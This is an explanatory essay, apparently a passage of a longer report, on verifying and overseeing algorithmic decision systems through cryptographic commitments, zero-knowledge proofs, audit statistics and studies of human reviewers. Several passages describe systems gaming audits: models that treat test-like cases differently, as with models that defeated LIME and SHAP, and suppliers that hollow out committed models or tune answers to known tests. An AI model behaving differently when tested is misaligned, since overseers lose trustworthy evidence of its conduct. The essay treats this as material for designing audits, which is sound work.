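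The benefits agency would probably have to change its plans under this proposal. Green counts a model as trustworthy only if outsiders can see its source code, its training data and how its developers built it, so a supplier's secret model would fail. A complex model might pass if the supplier disclosed all this and the model did well in rigorous tests. For decisions that need a lot of discretion, Green would rely on people alone rather than use an untrustworthy model.

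*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator can take the blame for the failure of a system she barely controlled. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Officer 31 is easy to blame in this way because his name is on the refusal. If the agency disciplined him and left the rest of the process unchanged, it could claim that somebody had answered for the refusal, but next month's letters would still go to the wrong addresses.

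In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop". In early work on remotely controlled machines, the loop was real. Sensors sent information to a person, who sent instructions back and saw their effect. In everyday speech, being "in the loop" only means being kept informed. Wilson and colleagues argue that the phrase lets sellers of decision systems suggest that a person has the first kind of control when their role is closer to being kept informed. They call this "humanwashing", after "greenwashing", and recommend asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

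Their criticism fits the invented agency closely. After officer 31 refuses a claim, he never learns whether the claimant was honest. The supplier does receive his decision as training data, but Wilson and colleagues note that nobody designed such learning loops to provide oversight.

The AI Act tries to address one weakness of human reviewers, automation bias, by naming it in the law. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that this is adequate, arguing that the Act's focus on suppliers does not properly address design and context as causes of the bias. They also question whether the Act should require only awareness. A supplier could comply by putting a warning in the manual, even if the agency using the system gave its caseworkers seven minutes per file. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions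 to verify the output.

### An experiment with a falling drone

A restrictive interface can also prevent reviewers' mistakes by blocking options the software classifies as dangerous, so that a tired or distracted person cannot choose them. But if an organisation employs a human reviewer so that somebody is responsible, taking away the reviewer's choices may defeat that purpose. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied this dilemma by measuring how responsible people felt.

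The 274 participants watched ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each one the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one of the six possible actions, depending on their group. In the first nine videos the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and the participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

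People with only one available action felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. People with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups either. Accuracy improved only in the group with one action, where the software had already made the choice.

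Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening the sense of responsibility, provided that a meaningful choice remains. But their results give little reason to expect greater accuracy as well, because restricting the choice made people more accurate only when it left them no choice at all.

The study's participants had nothing real at stake and presumably little experience of drones, and it measured how responsible they felt, so it cannot settle who is responsible for a crash. In the final flight, no available action would have saved the drone, yet people who had several buttons felt more responsible than those who had one. This suggests that people's sense of responsibility can differ from their actual responsibility. An agency could exploit this by giving its caseworkers a choice that changes nothing. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices,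 which they think should not satisfy the AI Act.

### What defenders reply

Defenders can accept most of these criticisms and still want a reviewer. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, since some operators catch errors. They warn against abandoning human oversight before anyone has said clearly what would make it effective. If oversight fails because a caseworker lacks time or authority, the agency can provide them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into what makes jobs satisfying, suggests that designers can also influence motivation. A reviewer who identifies with her role and sees her contribution as meaningful is more likely to have the right intentions, although no interface will stop someone who means harm.

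Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that reviewers of good character and judgement can use an opaque system responsibly without understanding the model, if they have a minimum of knowledge about what the system does. In one of their examples, a security system flags an unarmed person as a threat. The guard doesn't know why, but he looks at the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. Wood and Rebera think a good decision-maker notices what matters in a situation in ways that nobody could write down as rules.

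The guard could correct the system because he had his own view of the facts. A caseworker is in a similar position if she has bank statements to read, but in a much worse one if the flag is the only sign of fraud in the file. Appealing to unwritten judgement also makes accountability harder, because if she cannot put her grounds into words, the tribunal faces an opaque caseworker as well as an opaque model. She would still have to commit to a reason that the claimant could challenge.

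Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement about a particular prediction or decision, so his criticism does not apply to the analysts and compliance officers in Gaube and colleagues' framework. He wants the agency to prove, before it starts using the model, that its caseworkers can do what it says they will do. None of the policies he surveyed required such a test. He does not want to remove the caseworker and let the model run alone.

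## What can be verified without opening the model

People who hold these four views disagree about how much outsiders can verify while a model stays closed, how often human reviewers catch its errors, what the law should accept, and who is responsible when a decision turns out to be wrong. Cryptography and statistics can settle part of the first dispute, because both let an outsider check certain claims about a model without seeing inside it.

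### A sealed model

If the benefits agency published its whole fraud model, a claimant could still wonder whether the agency had used that model on her, or whether an official who disliked her had added her name to the list. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to answer her that works even if the model stays secret. The goal is procedural regularity, which means the agency decides every case under the same rule and fixes that rule before it knows whose cases it will decide. Anyone given the rule and the data should also be able to reproduce each decision.

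In the benefits agency, the scheme would start with a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a document in a sealed envelope.

1. Before the month begins, the agency draws a long random value and computes *c* = H(model, random value). H is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The agency publishes *c* somewhere that establishes the date, such as a newspaper or an official gazette.
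2. When a claim arrives, the agency runs the model and publishes similar commitments to the claimant's data and to the model's output.
3. The agency adds a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model, applied to the committed data, gives the committed output. Anyone can check this proof, and nobody learns anything else about the model or the claimant from it.
4. If the claimant appeals, a tribunal can order the agency to hand over the model and the random value. The tribunal then computes the hash itself and compares the result with *c*.

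The agency cannot switch models after publishing *c*, because nobody can feasibly find a second model that produces the same string. The random value keeps the contents secret. Suppose the agency committed only to its threshold for flagging claims, a number between 0.01 and 0.99. Without the random value, a fraudster could hash all 99 possibilities and see which one matched *c*.

An agency might still lose the random value, or claim to have lost it. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could then punish the agency and assume that the missing file would have counted against it, as courts may do when somebody destroys evidence. They prefer to use zero-knowledge proofs, which avoid the problem because an agency that had sealed a meaningless file could not prove that its decisions came from that file.

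If the agency also sends caseworkers some randomly chosen claims, an official who wants to investigate a particular person can redraw the sample until that person's name comes up. A computer can redraw it thousands of times in a few minutes. Kroll and colleagues propose having the software compute the whole draw from one starting number. The agency would derive that number from a secret value it had committed to in advance, a random value from an outside source and the claimant's identification number. Anyone who later received these values could repeat the draw and get the same names.

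### How a proof can convince someone who cannot see the model

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the techniques behind such proofs. The agency rewrites the model's calculation as a long list of equations and commits to the intermediate values. Because a neural network mostly multiplies numbers and adds up the results, many of the equations set a sum of terms equal to a certain total. The sumcheck method tests these totals using random questions.

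Suppose a claimant's score is the sum of two parts, 10 and 30, and a dishonest official reports 60 instead of 40. The line 10 + 20*x* gives the true parts, 10 when *x* is 0 and 30 when *x* is 1. The official must send the checker a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 60, so he cannot send the true one and sends 20 + 20*x* instead. The checker picks a random *x*, say 7. The official's line gives 160, but the committed data give 150, so the checker knows the official lied.

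Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the official could get away with a false total only if the checker happened to pick the crossing point from an enormous range of numbers. Two terms would be simpler to add directly, but each round of sumcheck halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. In practice, a hash function usually supplies the random questions, which lets the agency produce the proof alone and publish it. A proof is zero-knowledge only if it also uses techniques that hide the values the checker would otherwise see.

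### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the model gave a claim a score of 0.80, but not that the score was sensible. If the agency had committed to a model that flagged everyone born in March, all its proofs would still be valid. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy.

An agency can also prove some properties of the rule itself, for instance that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's sex had been different. This would not settle the complaint about groups A and B, because the model may never have used group membership, and no calculation inside it can establish who is honest.

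Fixing the rule in advance also protects people less in a benefits agency than in a lottery. Kroll and colleagues point out that giving extra weight to a particular combination of postcode, sex and birth month can be enough to single out one person. Whoever wrote such a rule would need to know who was likely to apply, and a benefits agency knows many of its future claimants because they have claimed before.

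The proof also doesn't check whether the data are accurate. If the agency's file wrongly says that a claimant has just moved, the proof confirms only that the score was computed correctly from that file. All 40 of the refusals that followed undelivered letters could have had valid proofs. A proof also wouldn't reveal that an official had flagged a claim by hand, unless somebody compared the number of flagged claims with the number of proofs.

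A committee would therefore not need to rely on the agency's word about whether the same model had scored all 10,400 claims. A claimant could rule out tampering with her score but still would not know what had raised it.

### How long proofs take

For years, proofs took too long to be useful for large models. As late as November 2025, *DiFR* (2025), which proposes a cheaper kind of check, described them as impractical for production. It cited a general-purpose system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token, meaning a word or part of a word, for a language model with seven billion parameters. (Parameters are the internal values that training adjusts.)

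These proofs have since become much faster. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). In the same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported proofs for a 32-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor. The table lists figures for both, along with two earlier systems from Xia and colleagues' survey. The developers measured their own systems on different hardware and under different conditions, so the times are not directly comparable.

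| System | Language model | Reported proving time | Keeps the model secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, a small early model | 21.8 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token | About 110 tokens a second, in texts of up to 1,024 tokens | Yes |

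FlashProve reaches its speed by handling 24 texts at once. A single proof takes 58.8 seconds, according to *Maverick* (2026), which proposes a different verification method. Solberg explains that, by default, each FlashProve proof certifies only the one token that follows the text. That would be enough for a model that answers "flag" or "pass", but not for one that drafts a refusal letter. Checking a proof takes 17 to 21 seconds. According to Help Net Security, producing proofs takes 72 to 94 times the resources of running the model normally.

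A fraud model that uses tabular data would usually be far smaller than any model listed in the table. Even if each proof took as long as zkGPT's, one server could produce 10,400 of them in 63 hours, less than a tenth of a month. If the agency instead used a 32-billion-parameter language model to process 4,096 tokens of each claimant's file, Sable would need about 267 hours. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents a request, that would cost about $670 a month.

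Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that proofs of this kind would leak a secret model's parameters after about 20,000 uses, which the agency would reach in less than two months. Sable is therefore meant for models that anyone can download, and a supplier that wants to keep its model secret would need something like FlashProve.

Both systems also prove statements about a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a reply computed the ordinary way could differ from what the proof covers. In one of Solberg's tests, the whole-number version and the original model ranked the same next token highest at 86.3% of positions. An agency would have to use the whole-number version for its real decisions and measure that version's accuracy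 too.

Computing time is therefore a weak excuse for an agency with a modest model, although the agency may struggle to find a supplier. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied sold such proofs, and concluded that the technique still needed research and development for the largest models. The software that makes and checks the proofs can also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team formally proved that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but does not guarantee that the code matches it.

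Suppliers can also prove how they trained a model. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla 2024) describes proofs that a dataset has certain statistical properties and that a particular model was trained on it. Anyone can check such a proof, whereas auditors have a conflict of interest because the companies they audit have usually paid them. For a simple model trained on four gigabytes of data, the proof multiplied the work of training by about 4,000, so a one-minute training run would take nearly three days.

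*ZKBoost* (2026) extends the idea to XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees and is popular for tables of data like the agency's. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of trees, and 50 to 100 trees were enough for high accuracy in its tests. A benefits agency could use such a proof to show that the supplier had trained the model on the agency's own records, but the proof would not reveal errors in those records.

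### What 3,000 clean tests show

An outsider can test whether a model works by running it on test cases and comparing its outputs with the right answers. This is called a black-box test because the tester sees only inputs and outputs.

Suppose an auditor takes 3,000 real claims at random, changes only the claimant's nationality in each file and runs the model again. Not one flag changes. The auditor cannot conclude that nationality never matters, because she may have been lucky, but she can calculate how lucky. If the model would change its answer in a proportion *p* of claims, the chance of seeing no change in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. She sets this equal to 5% and solves for *p*:

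(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 3,000 tests, *p* is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance, so she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%. A single changed flag would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

Even a rate of 0.1% would affect ten of the agency's 10,000 honest claimants each month, and the auditor would need 30,000 clean tests to lower the limit to one person a month. The test also covers only the direct use of nationality, so it would miss any indirect effect on foreign nationals.

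To find that kind of problem, the auditor has to compare how often the model wrongly flags honest people in different groups. Suppose the true rates are 4% for group A and 2% for group B. She accepts a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists (the significance level), and wants an 80% chance of finding this gap (the power of the test). In the standard formula, these choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84:

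*n* per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The agency handles about 5,000 honest claimants from each group every month, so roughly a week's claims would be enough. An agency a tenth of its size would need more than two months. Smaller gaps take much longer to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates.

The auditor must also know who is honest. She can treat all unflagged claimants as honest with little error, since only about one in 98 of them is a fraud. For flagged claimants, she depends on the caseworkers' decisions, including those about the 40 people who never received their letters. If all 40 belonged to group A, its measured rate would fall from 4% to 3.2%. She would then need about 2,760 honest claimants per group to detect the gap, even though the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

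### Claimants whom the tests miss

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the test cases are a random sample of the cases the agency will use the model on. Even then, it limits only the average error rate across all claimants. Suppose one claimant in 500 is living in a refuge after fleeing a violent partner. A random sample of 3,000 claims would contain about six such people. If the model handled all six correctly, it could still be wrong about as many as 39% of people in their position, by the exact formula that 3/*n* approximates. An auditor can collect more cases from this group only if she thinks to check it.

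The mix of claimants also changes. After a factory closes, for example, an agency may receive hundreds of claims from people with long work histories and large redundancy payments. The model has rarely processed such claims, so results from last year's claims would provide little evidence of how it handles them.

### Linking the tested model to the one in use

A good test result provides no assurance if the agency then uses a different model. Kroll and colleagues report that many American jurisdictions require voting software to be certified before an election, yet officials have often used updated, uncertified versions to get new features or fixes. A supplier that updates the fraud model a month after an audit, perhaps with good intentions, creates the same problem.

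A commitment can link the audited model to the model in use. The auditor asks that each test answer come with a proof against the agency's published *c*, and the proofs for real claims refer to the same *c*. If the supplier changes even one parameter, the agency has to publish a new commitment, and anyone can see that the audit no longer covers the model in use. A model that adjusts itself after every case would need a new commitment each time, so an agency that wants a lasting audit should keep its model fixed between audits. Infobae lists two related uses that Anthropic suggests for FlashProve. Independent evaluators could confirm that the model they test is the one offered to the public, and regulators could require companies to run only approved models.

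An auditor can provide much of the benefit of a cryptographic proof by keeping a copy of the committed model and rerunning randomly chosen past claims. If the agency had altered the output in 1% of claims, checking 300 would have a 95% chance of catching at least one alteration. Claimants would have to trust the auditor, however, whereas anyone can check a proof.

Xia and colleagues describe other methods of verification. Special hardware can quickly certify which program it ran, but everyone has to trust the manufacturer. Several parties can run the same calculation and settle any disagreement if at least one of them is honest. Statistical "fingerprints" of a model's internal activity require little computation, but they only make it unlikely that another model was substituted and don't rule it out.

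### Operators who answer auditors differently

Volkswagen designed the engine software in its diesel cars to recognise the conditions of an emissions test and reduce pollution only while the test lasted. A commitment would not have exposed this, because the cars carried the same software in the laboratory and on the road. A fraud model could likewise treat files that look like test cases more leniently. The models that defeated LIME and SHAP worked in a similar way.

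The remedy is to test on cases that the operator cannot recognise as tests. Under Kroll and colleagues' scheme, the agency commits to the data and output for every claim it decides. An auditor can wait until the end of the month, choose claims at random and demand to see them. The agency cannot behave better for the audit, because it decided every claim before anyone knew which ones the auditor would pick. The auditor still has to find out separately which claimants were honest.

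Later research has found that a supplier can mislead people who rely on the proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) cites a study of "hollow" language models, in which the supplier publishes a model's architecture but hides its parameters. The supplier can set many parameters to zero, or arrange them in certain patterns, so that the model does much less computation than its size suggests. Every proof would still be valid because the outputs would come from the committed parameters. An agency that had paid for a large model could detect any loss of accuracy by testing the model on the agency's own claims. If accuracy had not suffered, the agency would have overpaid, but its claimants would be no worse off.

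### What deeper access adds

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should often see much more than inputs and outputs. They distinguish several levels of access, which would give an auditor of the fraud model the following.

| Level of access | What the auditor can use | What she could learn about the fraud model |
|---|---|---|
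| Black-box | Inputs of her choice and the resulting outputs | Error rates, and the effect of changing a fact in a file |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | How close unflagged claims came to the threshold |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the whole model, without being able to copy it | Which combinations of facts the model relies on |
| White-box | The whole model, including a copy | The same, with freedom to work on her own computers |
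| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data and the developer's own test results | That the supplier counted every refused claim as a fraud |

They argue that there are so many possible inputs that an auditor with black-box access has to guess which ones might cause trouble, and tests have missed rare failures that nobody thought to look for. If she can see a neural network's parameters, she can calculate which small changes to an input would alter the output most, and search in that direction.

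A tester working from outside cannot examine the parts of a system separately. For example, the supplier might have added a rule that flags every claim from one street, whatever the model's score. A black-box test would show only the combined result, so the tester might spend months looking for a fault in the model. Developers who know the test cases can also change the system's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

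Casper and colleagues add that black-box tests can reveal failures but cannot guarantee, without further assumptions, that there are none. The 3/*n* rule is consistent with this because it assumes that the agency's future claims will resemble the sample. Casper and colleagues think a better understanding of a model's internal workings could support stronger guarantees. In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether a language model panders to its users' politics. Showing that nothing in the model's internal activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones would be better evidence than any number of sample conversations. But they acknowledge that researchers have analysed networks this thoroughly only on simple tasks.

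*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. Volkswagen's software, which behaved differently during emissions tests, shows that this holds only if the operator cannot tell the auditor's cases from real ones. With that precaution, the paper's position is compatible with the case for deeper access, since neither denies that an auditor sometimes needs more than black-box access, though they differ over how often.

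### How much access a fraud model calls for

Most of Casper and colleagues' examples are language and image models, which accept a practically unlimited variety of inputs. A fraud model might use only 40 yes-or-no facts. An auditor couldn't test all of the roughly one trillion combinations, but she could take one claimant's file and test every change to one or two facts in 821 runs. She would see, for example, how a recent move and a new bank account interact.

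An auditor without white-box access would have a harder time finding a fault that appears only when six specific facts change together, because each file has nearly four million such combinations. If the model consists of decision trees, an auditor with white-box access can read off which combinations it uses. The case for white-box access to a fraud model therefore depends on how complicated the model is, and the supplier has to disclose at least its complexity before anyone can judge that case.

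Neither kind of test would have revealed the agency's worst fault, which was that the supplier's training records listed 40 honest people a month as frauds. To discover this, an auditor would need outside-the-box access, including the records of returned post that Cobbe and colleagues' approach would preserve.

The supplier's trade secrets are a poor reason to settle for black-box tests. Suppliers object that auditors might leak these secrets, but Casper and colleagues argue that other industries already manage this risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors accept duties of confidentiality and rules against conflicts of interest. Auditors of models can run their analyses through an interface that never releases the model, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises. With such safeguards, an auditor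 could examine the model without opening it to claimants or competitors, much as de Laat proposed.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because nobody can interpret the results without knowing this. For example, an auditor might report that she reran 3,000 randomly chosen claims against the published commitment, found no altered outputs and never saw the training data. A committee learns much more from this than from a bare statement that the fraud model passed an audit, and its members can then ask the head of the agency why the auditor did not see the training data.

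## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

The tests described so far examine the model. An agency that relies on caseworkers to correct the model's errors has to test the caseworkers too. The figure it is most likely to have is the share of flags they overturn, but that is a poor measure of how well they correct errors.

### Two caseworkers with the same override rate

Suppose two caseworkers each review 600 flagged claims in a month, half of them from honest people. Paul overturns 20% of the flags without reading the files. Maya reads the files and overturns 30% of the incorrect flags and 10% of the correct ones.

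| | Paul | Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags overturned | 60 | 90 |
| Right flags overturned | 60 | 30 |
| Honest claimants refused | 240 | 210 |
| Fraudulent claims refused | 240 | 270 |
| Correct decisions | 50% | 60% |

Maya and Paul each override the model 120 times. Paul's decisions are right half the time, which is no better than refusing all 600 claims. Maya's are right more often, but she still refuses 210 honest people a month.

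Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, measures the difference between them. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well a person tells two kinds of case apart:

*d′* = z(share of wrong flags overturned) − z(share of right flags overturned)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and smaller proportions give negative numbers. Maya's *d′* is z(0.30) − z(0.10) = −0.52 + 1.28, or about 0.76. Paul's two terms are equal, so his *d′* is 0.

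The criterion separately measures how much evidence a person wants before acting. It is the negative of the average of the same two z values, and Maya's is 0.90. If she became more willing to overturn flags but no better at telling wrong flags from right ones, she might overturn 150 wrong flags and 67 right ones. Her override rate would rise from 20% to 36%, while her *d′* would stay at 0.76. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the agency weighs refusing an honest person against paying a fraudulent one.

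The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers human oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Override rates don't measure this effect, and the agency cannot calculate *d′* from its own records because it records every refusal as a fraud. Researchers avoid this problem by giving people cases for which the researchers already know the correct answers.

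### 1,411 recruiters and bankers

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals stop a biased model from discriminating. They first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

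The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would do well. A "generic" model, which used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if their choices performed well. Of these, 460 worked without a model, 474 saw the fair model's recommendations and 477 saw the generic model's. Each recommendation came with an overall grade for the applicant and a LIME explanation that marked every characteristic with pluses or minuses. The researchers told participants whether their model took gender and nationality into account.

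*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) compares the applicants participants chose with those the models recommended. Even when the model graded one applicant far above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one.

| Average result | No model | Generic model | Fair model |
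|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid by applicants the bankers chose | 109 | 110 | 107 |
| Repaid by applicants the model recommended | – | 120 | 115 |
| Sums solved by applicants the recruiters chose | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Sums solved by applicants the model recommended | – | 65 | 61 |

The professionals did no better than if they had picked at random, whether or not they had a model. Most of those with a model would have earned significantly more by following its advice, although the real gain may be smaller because the study did not test the models on a separate set of applicants.

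Participants ignored much of the good advice they received, but the generic model's bad advice still changed whom they chose. Without a model, participants favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the gender bias but did not reduce German participants' bias against Italians. The generic model moved choices towards men, and according to the conference paper it turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. One passage in the full report says only that it reduced discrimination against men, and another suggests that the reversal was clearest among male participants. The generic model also increased bias against Italians, most of all among Italian participants, who had shown none without it.

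Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow automated advice, rather than automation bias. The people affected still faced the drawbacks of both, because the advice changed too few choices to improve them but shifted enough in one direction to disadvantage a group.

Asking reviewers about their own conduct would not have revealed this. Participants who said they relied on the model were no more likely to follow it, and those given the fair model did not rate it as fairer. In interviews, 13 of them described their role as representing their employer's perspective and did not seem willing to challenge its guidelines. A caseworker with the same attitude would be a weak check on a model that discriminates in a way her agency has come to accept.

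Participants in the experiment saw only the facts available to the model, so they lacked the information that should be a reviewer's main advantage. Maya, for example, can read bank statements or telephone a claimant.

### Earlier results from laboratories and offices

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judging, describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted how defendants would behave. Those who saw an algorithm's recommendation were more accurate than those who did not, but significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone.

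*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, although this effect disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, and better than either alone when the person was. It therefore matters a great deal whether the caseworker has information that the model lacks.

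In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when a fault caused Allegheny County's child-welfare software to display some wrong risk scores. Staff who screened calls about possible abuse were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. This may be because they could compare the score with the caller's account.

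Some reviewers have failed to catch a system's errors. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. *Man and machine* reports that judges given a pretrial risk score in one study followed its recommendation 70% of the time, and that some judges elsewhere outperformed algorithmic recommendations. However, the defendant's race helped predict when judges departed from sentencing advice, so overrides can introduce errors as well as correct them.

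Some reviewers have too little time on each case to notice errors. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. At 1.2 seconds per case, the benefits agency's caseworkers would finish the month's 600 flags in 12 minutes and would have no time to open a bank statement.

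Very short review times are good evidence that review is a formality, but longer times are only weak evidence that it works. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues found that people spent an average of 55 seconds on each item whether they judged it correctly or not. After adjusting for other differences between participants, those who spent longer on the whole task caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

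### Which errors people miss

Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted mistakes in some of them. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect, and half of them also had to enter the right value whenever they rejected one.

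This small extra task made people reject fewer figures. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though the difference disappeared in a more detailed analysis. For the agency, this qualifies the warning from Sterz and colleagues about requiring a report for each override. Such a rule would probably leave more wrong flags in place, but it might also prevent some careless overrides. Requiring an equally long explanation for upholding a flag would be fairer.

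How often people noticed a mistake depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the mistakes that could be seen only by applying the accounting rules, even though the rules were on the screen. A caseworker who reliably spots a mistyped income may therefore still miss a claimant who qualifies for an exception. An agency that tests its staff only on clerical errors would overestimate how well they catch errors overall.

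More accurate models may also leave mistakes that are harder to see. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (*Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, 2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces that commercial face-recognition software had wrongly matched. They chose pairs from three levels of security. At the lowest level, between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 comparisons of different people would produce a false match, and at the highest, between one in 100,000 and one in a million would.

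Volunteers could catch some false matches, but they caught fewer at the stricter settings, as one would expect, since two strangers whom strict software confuses usually look very alike. They also did better with some companies' software than with others', although the four products had comparable accuracy. A buyer that looks only at error rates could therefore choose software whose errors its staff cannot spot. The volunteers did not know what the software had decided, so the study measures how hard the errors were to spot but not any tendency to defer to the software.

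The same reasoning may apply to the benefits agency. If it raised the flagging threshold from 0.50 to 0.70, it would flag fewer honest people, but the files of the honest people it still flagged would probably look more suspicious, so Maya might clear a smaller share of them.

### How a recommendation changes the standard of proof

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) studied how advice affects how much evidence people require. Their 290 participants judged whether some of the words in a set of 16 shared a given theme. Many sets contained misleading words. Some participants worked alone, while others had help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI either recommended an answer, recommended and explained one, recommended one and let people explore alternatives, or helped them explore the evidence without recommending an answer.

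Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received a recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than those who worked alone. Their criterion for accepting a theme was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation and 0.34 lower with an explained one. People who explored the evidence with the AI's help but received no recommendation kept roughly the same standard as those who worked alone.

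If a flag and its explanation shifted Maya's standard by 0.34, she would need less evidence to believe that a claim was fraudulent. Her *d′* would still be 0.76, but each month she would overturn 58 wrong flags instead of 90, and 16 correct flags instead of 30, so another 32 honest people would lose their money. We can't conclude from word puzzles that a caseworker's standard would shift this far, but a shift of that size could affect this many people.

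Benk and Miller found that participants with more knowledge relevant to the puzzles showed the same shift as those with less. They write that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but their participants were members of the public, and experienced fraud investigators might behave differently.

A similar shift may have been much larger among people reviewing AI-made adverts. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes a system in which AI models flag faults in the adverts and human reviewers accept or reject each finding. The five reviewers accepted 75% of the findings about how the product looked, but only 46% of these findings matched labels from people who had not seen them. Some of the difference may come from real faults that the labellers missed, and five reviewers are too few for a general estimate.

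The flags also made reviewers agree more with one another. When neither could see the AI's findings, one reviewer marked far fewer scenes as faulty than a colleague did. With the findings visible, that reviewer marked 59% as faulty, close to the other reviewers' 64%. An agency that treats agreement between caseworkers as a sign of accuracy could be misled, because they may agree as a result of seeing the same flags.

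### Whether explanations help the reviewer

An explanation of the flag may not help the caseworker, even if it helps the claimant. In Benk and Miller's experiment, explanations did not make people more accurate and were associated with the largest fall in their standard of evidence. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, all participants received explanations with their recommendations, and the explanations did not prevent discrimination. No group saw the recommendations alone, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations reduced or increased discrimination.

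Reviewers may miss errors because the explanations they see are one-sided. LIME's explanation of a flag, for example, does not include an argument that the claimant is honest. Recchia and colleagues tested the effect of showing people an argument for each answer.

In one study, 192 participants answered difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, with help from an OpenAI chatbot. The chatbot's initial answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Participants first gave their own answer, then questioned the chatbot, then answered again. Half also read arguments that a model had written for both possible answers.

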